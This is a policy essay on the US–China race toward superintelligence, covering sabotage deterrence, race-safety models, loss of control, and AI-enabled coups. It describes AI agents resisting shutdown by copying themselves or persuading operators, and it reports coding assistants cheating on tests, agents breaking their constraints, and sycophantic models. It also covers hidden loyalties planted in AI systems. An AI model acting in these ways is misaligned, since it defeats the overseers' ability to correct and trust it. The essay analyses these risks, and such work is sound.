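- If *C* is 5 but the rival would also stop, and the state values the resulting safety at 30, sabotage needs to succeed more than 65 percent of the time.

Abecassis worries about the route that raises *C* to 40. He thinks a rival that could only delay the project would have to threaten broader punishment, which is far more dangerous. The last case supports the view that threats and agreements work best together, because an agreement gives the state something in return for stopping. If the rival would not stop, giving up could mean defeat, and the state would have even more reason to race.

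If ASI is decisive, a rival has a strong reason to sabotage the project, but the racing state may value winning enough to accept the sabotage. A government that took loss of control seriously would value winning less and would be easier to deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats aimed at the most dangerous methods, such as fully automated research, might push the state toward safer ones. The state would also have to spend resources protecting its project, and it would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. These gains would slow a race and make the state's intentions clearer, but they would not by themselves deter it from racing. Hendrycks and Khoja add that in practice no state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a strong response.

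### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates RAND's doubts about whether a rival could carry out its threats. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. He adds that a state could prevent an attack by completing its ASI first. The threat might then encourage it to hurry. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near paranoia.

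The racing state can also make threats. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that even a cyberattack on an American ASI project was too risky. Hendrycks and Khoja cite essentially the same threat to show that vague red lines can deter. If that threat has protected the American power grid, it might also protect American data centers, which would weaken MAIM.

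Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could refuse the standoff by threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardening its data centers and concealing its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a MAIM standoff without clear lines, and it would preserve the possibility of an outright American victory. An advocate of racing who took this course would have to accept the cost of hardening and make the threat of retaliation believable. Greater secrecy would also make it harder for the United States to reassure anyone about its plans for ASI.

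Delaney multiplies three probabilities to estimate about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would restrain the race. He thinks it 70 percent likely that China expects an American ASI to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would act and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down.

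The same figures imply a 42 percent chance of serious sabotage. They also imply about a 17 percent chance of the outcome most likely to lead to war, in which China sabotages American projects and the United States refuses to yield. Delaney's percentages are personal judgments, and he notes that they depend on each other, since China would be less likely to sabotage American projects if it expected the United States to escalate. Even so, someone who put the chance of that outcome at half his estimate would have a strong reason to avoid the race.

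Russia makes the standoff less mutual. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the strategy for general readers, says Vladimir Putin might resort to sabotage because he has little chance of getting the technology first. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country with a weak AI program might even prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models. The United States could offer China mutual restraint or threaten to retaliate against Chinese data centers, but neither the offer nor the threat would mean as much to a country with few advanced projects of its own to limit or lose.

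### Resilience and restraint without threats

Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and use transparency and restraint to make the promise more believable. Each would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and gather the best intelligence it could on the other's progress and on accidents and misuse. Above all, each would disperse and defend its AI facilities, strengthen cybersecurity and prepare critical services to operate through disruption, so that its society would be hard to cripple.

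He thinks MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War. In his account, peace between the nuclear powers depended on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, which made striking first pointless. MAIM would make first strikes official policy. He would rather protect the ability to retaliate, by whatever means, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

Frelinger and Mueller take a similar approach in the AGI Rideout strategy, the plan for a more resilient AI sector. They would also have the United States develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to get through the transition to AGI without a strategic disaster, however fast it comes, rather than to win the race or slow it. RAND has also published an argument that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it were better at withstanding and recovering from AI accidents,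 and that would reduce the value of coming first.

Mazarr's proposal depends on a gradual transition. He expects ASI to emerge through a thousand small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and to take years to produce new weapons and goods. Neither side would then face sudden defeat, and a promise not to attack would be easy to keep. Katzke and Futerman assume the opposite because advocates of racing do. If a single project could suddenly make China defenseless, a hardened American project would frighten China more, and an American promise would do little to reassure it. Mazarr says his strategy has shock absorbers for such a moment, but he adds that the picture could change if one clear threshold appeared.

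Frelinger and Mueller's countermeasures could help even then, if they worked fast enough. If China could protect its nuclear forces from AI-enabled weapons, it would have less reason to attack an American project, and the United States would gain less by finishing the project. Making ASI less decisive in this way would weaken the incentive to race without requiring either government to trust the other.

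The two approaches give opposite advice on data center security, so a government cannot fully follow both. Supporters of MAIM want data centers vulnerable enough to be sabotaged, while the RAND strategists want them resilient. Delaney suggests some work that makes sense under either approach, including research on verifying agreements and making AI safe.

### What each outcome would do to the 2024 argument

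If sabotage works reliably, a race for monopoly would fail even without a war. This would confirm Katzke and Futerman's claim that racing defeats itself, since a state would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that its rivals could ruin with malware or a few insiders. It would also weaken their case that states need to trust each other, because fear of sabotage would restrain even a government that trusted nobody.

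If sabotage does not work, a rival that fears an American ASI loses the mildest way to stop one. It can accept defeat, hope that the danger is exaggerated, or use missiles and risk nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman's argument then depends on the rival being desperate enough to use missiles, the least likely kind of attack judging by the historical evidence. An advocate of racing could fairly say that this makes the threat of preemption much less believable, though an attack would be far worse if it came.

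The evidence so far better fits a middle case, in which sabotage slows projects without ending them. The United States and China could then spend years damaging each other's data centers while both continued toward ASI. An advocate of racing might accept this, but the American lead would have to survive both the attacks and the resources spent defending against them. Developers would also be working on the most dangerous technology of the race while foreign agents tried to corrupt their models, and a fault meant to make a model fail might instead make it harder to control.

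## The dangers that remain if no rival attacks

Katzke and Futerman argue that even if China never struck an American ASI project and failed to sabotage it, the United States would still face two dangers from the project itself. The developers might lose control of the ASI and be unable to constrain it even if it acted in ways they had never intended. Or they might keep control, and the few people in charge could use the ASI against their own country.

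### Why an uncontrolled ASI would threaten its owner

Unlike a nuclear weapon, an ASI could act on its own, and Katzke and Futerman think much of its military value would lie in doing so. Developers would therefore probably build it as an agent that pursues goals. They would have to specify those goals correctly, and even then the system might learn slightly different ones in training. Rendall and colleagues explain that developers may not notice the difference because reinforcement learning, a common training method, rewards a system for what it does, and many different goals can produce the same rewarded behavior. The difference may appear only when the system faces a situation unlike those in its training.

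The system could be dangerous without being hostile or conscious. More money, computing power and freedom of action help with almost any goal, and an agent can achieve very little once it is switched off. So a capable agent with a harmless-looking aim could have reason to resist its operators. They might be unable to shut it down if it had already copied itself to other computers or persuaded someone to leave it running.

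Nobody knows how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such an AI need not be superintelligent or beyond human control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the likelihood. They make three claims about what the case for racing implies for the risk:

- an ASI that could defeat any military would, if uncontrolled, be a mortal threat to the state that built it;
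- only very fast progress is likely to give one state a decisive advantage, and fast progress leaves the least time to develop methods of control;
- a race encourages states to move resources from research on control to research on capability.

The claim about military power is nearly true by definition, because if no army could resist the ASI, the army of the country that built it could not either. An advocate of racing might answer that an ASI in a data center has no drones or interceptors until somebody builds them, so its developers could contain it if it misbehaved early. But the case for racing assumes that ASI would turn designs into weapons very quickly, and a state in a race would be in a hurry to let it do so.

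### Whether a decisive advantage makes loss of control more likely

Katzke and Futerman's condition that ASI must bring a sudden leap in power could also make ASI harder to control. To be decisive, an ASI would have to beat today's armies, other advanced AI systems and any plausible alliance. It would probably have improved extremely fast to get there, perhaps because AI systems had taken over AI research. Methods that control one generation of AI may fail on a successor that is many times as capable, and researchers would have little time to find new ones.

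The claim that fast progress leads to poor control is disputable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the usual reply, that research on alignment (getting AI to act as its designers or users intend) may depend on having advanced AI. Researchers who study weak systems often cannot tell whether their results will hold for stronger ones. Strong systems could also do some of the research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher, and Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on help from future AI. If millions of AI researchers worked on control during an intelligence explosion, a few months might bring more progress than a decade of human effort.

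Using AI systems to do control research would help only if people could trust the results, and they need the research to find out whether they can trust advanced AI. People would also have to check the results at human speed, and some official would have to assign scarce computers to control research while a rival was catching up.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. He separates two sources of danger. Using a model of a given capability adds risk every month, and training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows adds risk with every gain in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both risks.

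Slowing down therefore lets developers reach each level of capability knowing more about safety, but it also prolongs their time at each level. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be, so delay greatly reduces the overall danger. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, delay would only prolong the exposure. Gan's baseline also assumes that safety research progresses at the same monthly rate however capable the models are. An advocate who expects AI to speed up safety research as much as everything else would reject that assumption.

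A decisive advantage makes loss of control more likely than a gradual transition would, unless work on control speeds up about as much as work on capability. Loss of control could still be unlikely, though. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the premise implies a "high" probability, which goes beyond what they argued. A rise from 1 percent to 3 percent would fit their reasoning just as well. Even 3 percent would be a large risk to accept if the loss might include the country and everyone in it, and their argument depends more on the severity of the outcome than on its likelihood.

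### How racers trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out a standard model of how competitors skimp on safety. Katzke and Futerman cite it.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

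Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team's payoff when a rival succeeds depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, while at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. All of them then choose the same safety level, *s*. A team that lowers its own level by a small amount, *d*, gains and loses as follows, where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is enmity and *m* is the maximum skill:

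- its chance of winning rises by *d*/*m*, and each win that it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*;
- its own AI becomes more dangerous, which costs it *d*/*n*, because it wins one time in *n*.

When *s* equals *m*/(*e* × *n*), no team gains by changing its choice. If that figure is 1 or more, every team is completely safe. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *m*/(*e* × *n*), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as skill matters more.

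Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas with a maximum skill of 2, so skill can count for up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
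| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

*Chance that the race ends in disaster*

Teams are generally more dangerous when they know each other's skill. A team that knows only its own skill takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak. When all the teams know each other's skill, the leader cuts its precautions whenever the second team is close behind, however good both are. But at low enmity, and where skill matters little, this knowledge can make the race safer. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own, extra teams reduce the risk, because a weak team becomes less likely to win. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum skill of 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

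The model is relevant to the case for racing mainly because of enmity, its measure of how bad each team thinks a rival's victory would be. Advocates who expect the loser of an ASI race to live at the winner's mercy are describing an enmity close to 1, the level at which teams in the model take the least care. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

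The result about information also complicates Sarah Kreps's suggestion, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that an open race might be more stable than a secret one, since her concern is war. In this model, two racers who could see exactly how close they were would be less likely to misjudge each other but more likely to cut corners on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions slow a team down, so their model is not evidence for that claim. In the model, each team chooses its safety level only once and cannot drop out or make a deal.

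### What later work adds

Later researchers removed some of these simplifications. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) divides the race into many rounds. In each round a team either follows safety precautions or ignores them, and the chance of disaster grows with the number of rounds in which the winner ignored them. Outsiders may find out that a team skipped precautions and refuse to use its product. That risk may restrain a company, but a secret government project has no customers to lose.

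Some of the behavior that mathematical models predict also appears in people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Their general willingness to take risks did not fully explain these choices. A laboratory game cannot reproduce the pressure on a government, but the finding suggests that whichever of the United States and China is behind may be the more reckless. An American lead could then make the Chinese project more dangerous, even if it gave American developers time to be careful.

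Gan illustrates how much a race could raise the risk of catastrophe, using inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this calculation, three companies racing at full speed finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the pace to suit all three, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is 4.1 percent. Gan does not claim that these figures estimate the real risk.

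The companies in his model go too fast for two reasons. Each wants the commercial prize for coming first, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for everyone. In his baseline, removing the prize closes more than 90 percent of the gap between the risk under racing and the risk under coordination. That figure falls to 69 percent if he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, and falls further if he removes the shared danger first. He cannot make the model fit the speed he assumes when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

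In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues attributed the danger to skimped precautions, so in their model a rule that forced every team to be careful would solve the problem. In Gan's calibration, forcing every company to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 percent, because the companies still move too fast. Gan also finds that one company's restraint helps far less than a rule that binds all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly in response.

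Information also has a different effect when competitors can respond to each other over time. Gan reports that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that choose how fast to advance, and found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This is probably because a firm cannot respond to a rival speeding up if it cannot see it happening. Armstrong's teams have no agreement to protect, so information can only intensify their rivalry. The 2026 result is more relevant to governments trying to hold back together, and it supports letting each side see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also found that racing can go on forever when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high.

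### Evidence from the present race

Most of the real evidence comes from companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in his 2025 chapter for the Kreps volume that corner-cutting has already begun. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their published safety policies at the time that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers got a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months.

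Brundage accepts that better testing by companies explains part of the change. If it explained all of it, he argues, companies would be fixing more known or easily found faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and widely sold coding assistants, including Anthropic's, cheated on programming problems.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add a case in which resources seem to have moved as Katzke and Futerman predict. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its team working on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and reporters found that it had not kept the promise.

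Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, say that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. They cite several official and company reports from 2026 of AI agents that knowingly broke the rules meant to constrain them. They think a race between states would make things worse by shortening the time for alignment research, encouraging secrecy and making it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Every developer also has to be cautious, because if one with a lower standard can cause a catastrophe, the least cautious developer sets the risk for everybody. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

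Governments can cut corners by dropping rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) calls the belief that a nation must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China. Abiri objects that the added speed would bring little advantage, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. He also argues that good rules often help innovation, and that in the long run deregulation removes the tools needed to keep AGI under human control. If he is right about innovation, safety and speed conflict less than they do in the models, and a state could be more careful without falling far behind.

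An advocate of racing can object that most of this concerns companies competing for customers, whereas a single national project would have no American competitor. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, and a national project could merge the leading American laboratories. The objection has some force against Gan's model and Brundage's examples, but the project would still be racing China, with more enmity than any company feels toward another. It would also have no outside testers, customers or press scrutiny when its models cheated.

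Rivals do share an interest in preventing loss of control, because neither gains if the other's ASI escapes. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think states have the same reason to share solutions to alignment, even ones they found alone. Sharing would reduce the danger without ending the race, if the laboratories took the time to use the solutions they received.

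### A decisive weapon at home

If developers do keep control of an ASI, Katzke and Futerman expect a small group to command it, such as a single company, the leader of a project or one part of the national security establishment. The case for racing assumes that an ASI could defeat any foreign army. If so, this group could also use it to defeat the rest of its own country, which has weaker defenses against an ASI than China does. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that an American monopoly could empower "internal dictators".

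Nothing in Aschenbrenner's picture of a dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers depends on the dictator being foreign.

A coup today needs many people, and some of them may refuse to take part. Officers have to pass on orders, soldiers have to carry them out, and civil servants have to keep the government running afterward. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow and failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

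*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, describes three ways a small group could use AI to take power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him. Developers could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army and government later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover and attack computer networks. The report recommends that AI developers and governments forbid AI from helping with coups, inspect systems for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest capabilities among several institutions.

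No one has yet staged a coup this way, so the report relies on reasoning about what more capable AI could do. But the first two routes to a coup it describes require much less than ASI, because an army with enough reliable robots would suffice. The danger of a coup may therefore begin before any state has a decisive advantage over its rivals.

Racing makes the report's safeguards harder to use. Katzke and Futerman say that an ASI built in a race would be developed through a fast, secret process closed to the public. Legislators cannot question a project they have not heard about, and judges take months to decide a case. The original Manhattan Project was so secret that Harry Truman, who was vice president for nearly three months in 1945, learned what it was only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president.

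Haste also affects how an ASI will respond to illegal orders. We expect soldiers to refuse such orders, and Katzke and Futerman argue that an ASI would likewise have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Developers would have to decide which principles it should follow, who interprets them, and how to test that it follows them. Operators would not fully control an ASI that can refuse them, so they would need to be sure that it refused only when it should. Resolving these questions requires lawyers and philosophers as well as engineers, and public debate, which a secret crash program has little time for.

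### Whether republican institutions could contain it

Katzke and Futerman also draw on a 2024 essay in *Isonomia Quarterly* by Daniel Deudney, an international relations theorist, and Devanshu Singh. The essay places ASI in the history of republicanism, which here means the tradition of preventing tyranny by dividing and limiting power. Elections, courts and separate branches of government come from that tradition, and they work because no single person or body is strong enough to ignore the others.

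ASI might break that condition. Rendall and colleagues quote Deudney and Singh, who write that it "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". A court can restrain a president because officials, police and soldiers will obey the court. If the president no longer needs them, it is unclear what the court could do. Katzke and Futerman conclude that effective limits on such power "seem incredible", and that the best remaining hope may be an enlightened despot, which the founders of the United States designed its constitution to avoid. If so, a race to ASI could not protect democracy, whoever won it.

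This argument is conditional, and Katzke and Futerman mostly state it that way. They show that somebody would have to design an ASI to answer to an elected legislature, or to need the consent of several institutions before it acts, and would have to do so before the system was finished, but they do not show that this is impossible.

### Replies from advocates of racing

Some advocates trust the constitution. Aschenbrenner hopes that the United States can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, stresses that the founders made the branches of government constrain each other. History gives them some support, since American presidents have had the authority to order a nuclear strike for about 80 years and the country is still a democracy. But a nuclear weapon is almost useless for governing because it cannot arrest a journalist,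 read everyone's messages or replace a police force that has refused an order. An ASI that could do the work of billions of people could do all of these, so the nuclear example is only mildly reassuring.

Another reply is to have several companies build ASI instead of one national project, so that none could dominate the others. Given the premise that ASI confers a decisive advantage, the companies would have to finish close enough together that the first could not overpower the rest. This might happen if two American companies were only a few weeks apart and could check each other, while both were years ahead of China. It would need luck, and it would last only as long as the companies stayed independent of each other and of the government.

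Keeping the laboratories separate to divide power would bring back the competition that a national project removes. In the 2013 model, more teams usually mean more danger, and in Gan's model each company races harder as the number of rivals grows. A government that merges its laboratories to keep control of ASI makes an accident less likely but concentrates power. The voluntary accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House in September 2026 does not resolve this trade-off. Gan notes that it provides for safety audits but does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

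A coalition of democracies, which Amodei favors, might do better. If several governments had to agree before an ASI took any military action, a would-be dictator in one of them could not use it alone. NATO offers a rough precedent, since using the American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe for allied aircraft requires the cooperation of both the United States and the host country. But most of the computers, companies and engineers are American, and allies who received only consultation and a share of the benefits could not stop an American faction from taking over the system. For the allies' consent to matter, the ASI would have to be unable to act without it, and the United States would have to accept that limit on its own weapon while hurrying to finish building it.

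### A flawed victory compared with defeat

An advocate of racing can accept all of this and still prefer to race because they think American dominance would be morally better than Chinese dominance. On that view, an American project with weak oversight has some chance of preserving elections and free speech, while a Chinese one has almost none.

Some invented numbers show how far this reply goes. Suppose an American voter rates four outcomes:

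- 100 for an American ASI under democratic control;
- 70 for a world in which both countries hold back;
- 20 for an American dictatorship armed with ASI;
- 0 for a Chinese victory.

If an American victory has an even chance of ending democracy, it is worth 60 to this voter, much better than defeat but worse than mutual restraint. Even if democracy were certain to fall, victory would be worth 20, compared with 0 for defeat. Victory is no better than defeat only for someone who is sure that democracy would end and thinks an American dictator would be as bad as a Chinese one. That opinion is not absurd, since life under a tyranny that nobody can overthrow might be much the same whichever country ran it, but Katzke and Futerman have not shown that it is correct.

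The danger to democracy therefore makes winning less valuable, but not worse than losing. It can change a country's decision only if mutual restraint is a real possibility. A voter who thought China would build ASI whatever the United States did would compare the value of winning (60) with the value of losing (0) and choose to race.

Loss of control makes both winning and losing the race worse, because an uncontrolled Chinese ASI would threaten Americans as much as an uncontrolled American one. A government that held back alone would avoid accidents in its own project but would still be exposed to accidents in its rival's. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a rational United States accepts a 10 percent risk of losing control because it sees a 20 percent chance that China will otherwise build ASI.

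## The reply that a lead buys safety and bargaining power

In that example, the United States accepts the 10 percent risk as it is. Advocates of racing reply that a country well ahead of its rivals could lower the risk first. It could pause development, learn to control the AI it already had, and still finish first. Once it had clearly won, it could offer the losers a settlement. On this view, the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe come mostly from a close race, and the remedy is a longer lead.

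### Getting ahead, slowing down and making a deal

Aschenbrenner proposed both halves of this plan in 2024. He argued that a lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would let American developers pause at the most dangerous moment. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he thought it should offer China a deal. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, Beijing would accept common safety rules and limits on who else could build it. Aschenbrenner expected China to agree because it would have no better choice. He also hoped the offer would prevent a last, desperate attempt to sabotage the American project.

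In "Machines of Loving Grace," Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries, and share the benefits with any country that supported it. As the coalition grew, its remaining opponents would do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. He compared this plan to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 program for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

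Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making its systems safe. He thought export controls were the best way to get that lead, though he admitted that the plan "may be futile". His company, Anthropic, has since argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped Chinese firms from evading export controls and distilling American models. It adds that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety.

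In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows its rivals are far behind has less reason to cut its precautions. A leader can also slow down without trusting anyone or waiting for a treaty.

Advocates add that it would be worse for the United States to stop alone, because China would then get ASI first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. Katzke and Futerman agree that a state does better to race if its rival is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and think a state can influence what its opponent does. The claim that stopping alone is worse than racing is therefore not an argument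 against mutual restraint.

*The Manhattan Trap* appeared after both 2024 plans, so neither is a reply to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the paper by name, as do Rendall and colleagues, but both groups are critics of racing. The rest of this section therefore tests the answer to Katzke and Futerman's dilemma that the advocates' plans imply.

### Amodei's call to slow down and stay ahead

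On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

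He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models were too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. If slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two", he writes, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

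Amodei proposes three steps:

- every leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees, which Anthropic has committed to do on its own;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult;
- democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

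According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, the last step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei also wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need", as quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. He would do this by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protecting models from theft and acting against distillation. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects.

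The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension between slowing down and widening the lead. For the United States alone, the two are compatible, because the lead makes the slowdown possible. The tension is over China, because Amodei's last step needs Beijing's cooperation, yet until then he wants to hold China back.

China's government objected to this. On 14 September, Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for the AI sector. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry also saw it as proof that the United States was pursuing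 technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator whom the Global Times consulted, observed that Amodei admits he would eventually need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead over it.

China's government takes the danger seriously in public, and in June Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" of AI. But Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that the government had rejected calls to slow down because it saw them as an American effort to assert technological dominance. Though public statements are a poor guide to what a government would accept in private talks, these show that an American plan to slow down from a position of strength can look to China's government like a plan to stay ahead.

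### How much time the present lead would buy

In late 2026, 80,000 Hours reported the latest measured gap, six and a half months. Nobody has measured how long the necessary safety work would take, but Amodei's figures, six months in the interview and up to two years in the essay, give a rough range.

If China keeps going at its present speed, a six-month delay shortens the United States' lead by six months, whether developers stop for six months or work at half speed for a year. The table shows where the United States would stand afterward.

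| American lead at the start | After a 6-month delay | After a 12-month delay | After a 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (if theft halved the present lead) | 3 behind | 9 behind | 21 behind |
| 6.5 months (latest measured gap) | 0.5 ahead | 5.5 behind | 17.5 behind |
| 12 months (low end of Anthropic's target) | 6 ahead | Level | 12 behind |
| 24 months (high end of the target) | 18 ahead | 12 ahead | Level |

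*Months ahead of or behind China*

At present, the United States could stay ahead only by taking the shortest delay in the range, which would leave it with a lead of about two weeks. Under Amodei's limit, it could not take the extra year or two he hopes for unless it first widened its lead or China slowed down too. That explains why he emphasizes chips so much.

The table also shows a tradeoff that advocates rarely mention, which is that a country can't use the same months of its lead for both safety and bargaining. A country that starts two years ahead and spends a year on safety still has a year's lead when it negotiates with its rival, but one that starts six and a half months ahead would use up its whole lead before finishing that year of safety work.

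The true range could be longer. In Gan's illustration of the AI companies' race, the safer, coordinated pace took 51 months longer than racing, although he does not offer this as a forecast. Months are also only a stand-in for risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favors a limit on the risk itself, such as a chance of existential catastrophe below 1 percent a month, which independent assessors would enforce. A year spent at that limit would carry a risk of about 11 percent, slightly more than the 10 percent in Katzke and Futerman's example.

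Some safety measures would take much less time than this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that worrying about AI safety has a negligible effect on the race, so small that it is unclear whether it would help or hurt. That is a good answer to people who oppose every safety rule in the name of beating China, but it does not cover a halt of six months or more, which the lead is supposed to make possible.

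### How theft shortens the lead

In 2025, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the United States had 10 times China's computing power and that this should give it a lead of one to two years. The ratio has since grown to about 16, but the measured lead is only six and a half months. If the estimate is about right, the United States has lost between 45 and 75 percent of the lead its hardware should give it. Distillation, theft and the ordinary spread of ideas probably account for much of the loss, though the skill of Chinese engineers and how each country uses its chips also matter.

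A Chinese company that learns from American models will progress more slowly when those models stop improving, so a pause might shrink the American lead less than the table suggests. But a laboratory that spends six months testing a powerful model before using it also gives foreign spies six months to steal it, and they can skip the tests. Miles Brundage warns, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that states could use stolen models more recklessly than the companies that made them. He also expects other states to stay close behind by default, limited mainly by how much computing power they have to run the models they obtain.

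So the plan needs much better security before a pause. But better security also lengthens the lead, which gives a rival more reason to fear the leader.

### The lead that would provoke an attack

Katzke and Futerman's dilemma applies here. A rival far behind has the most reason to attack, but a race close enough to deter an attack leaves no time for safety. Bauschard similarly objects to Amodei that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China.

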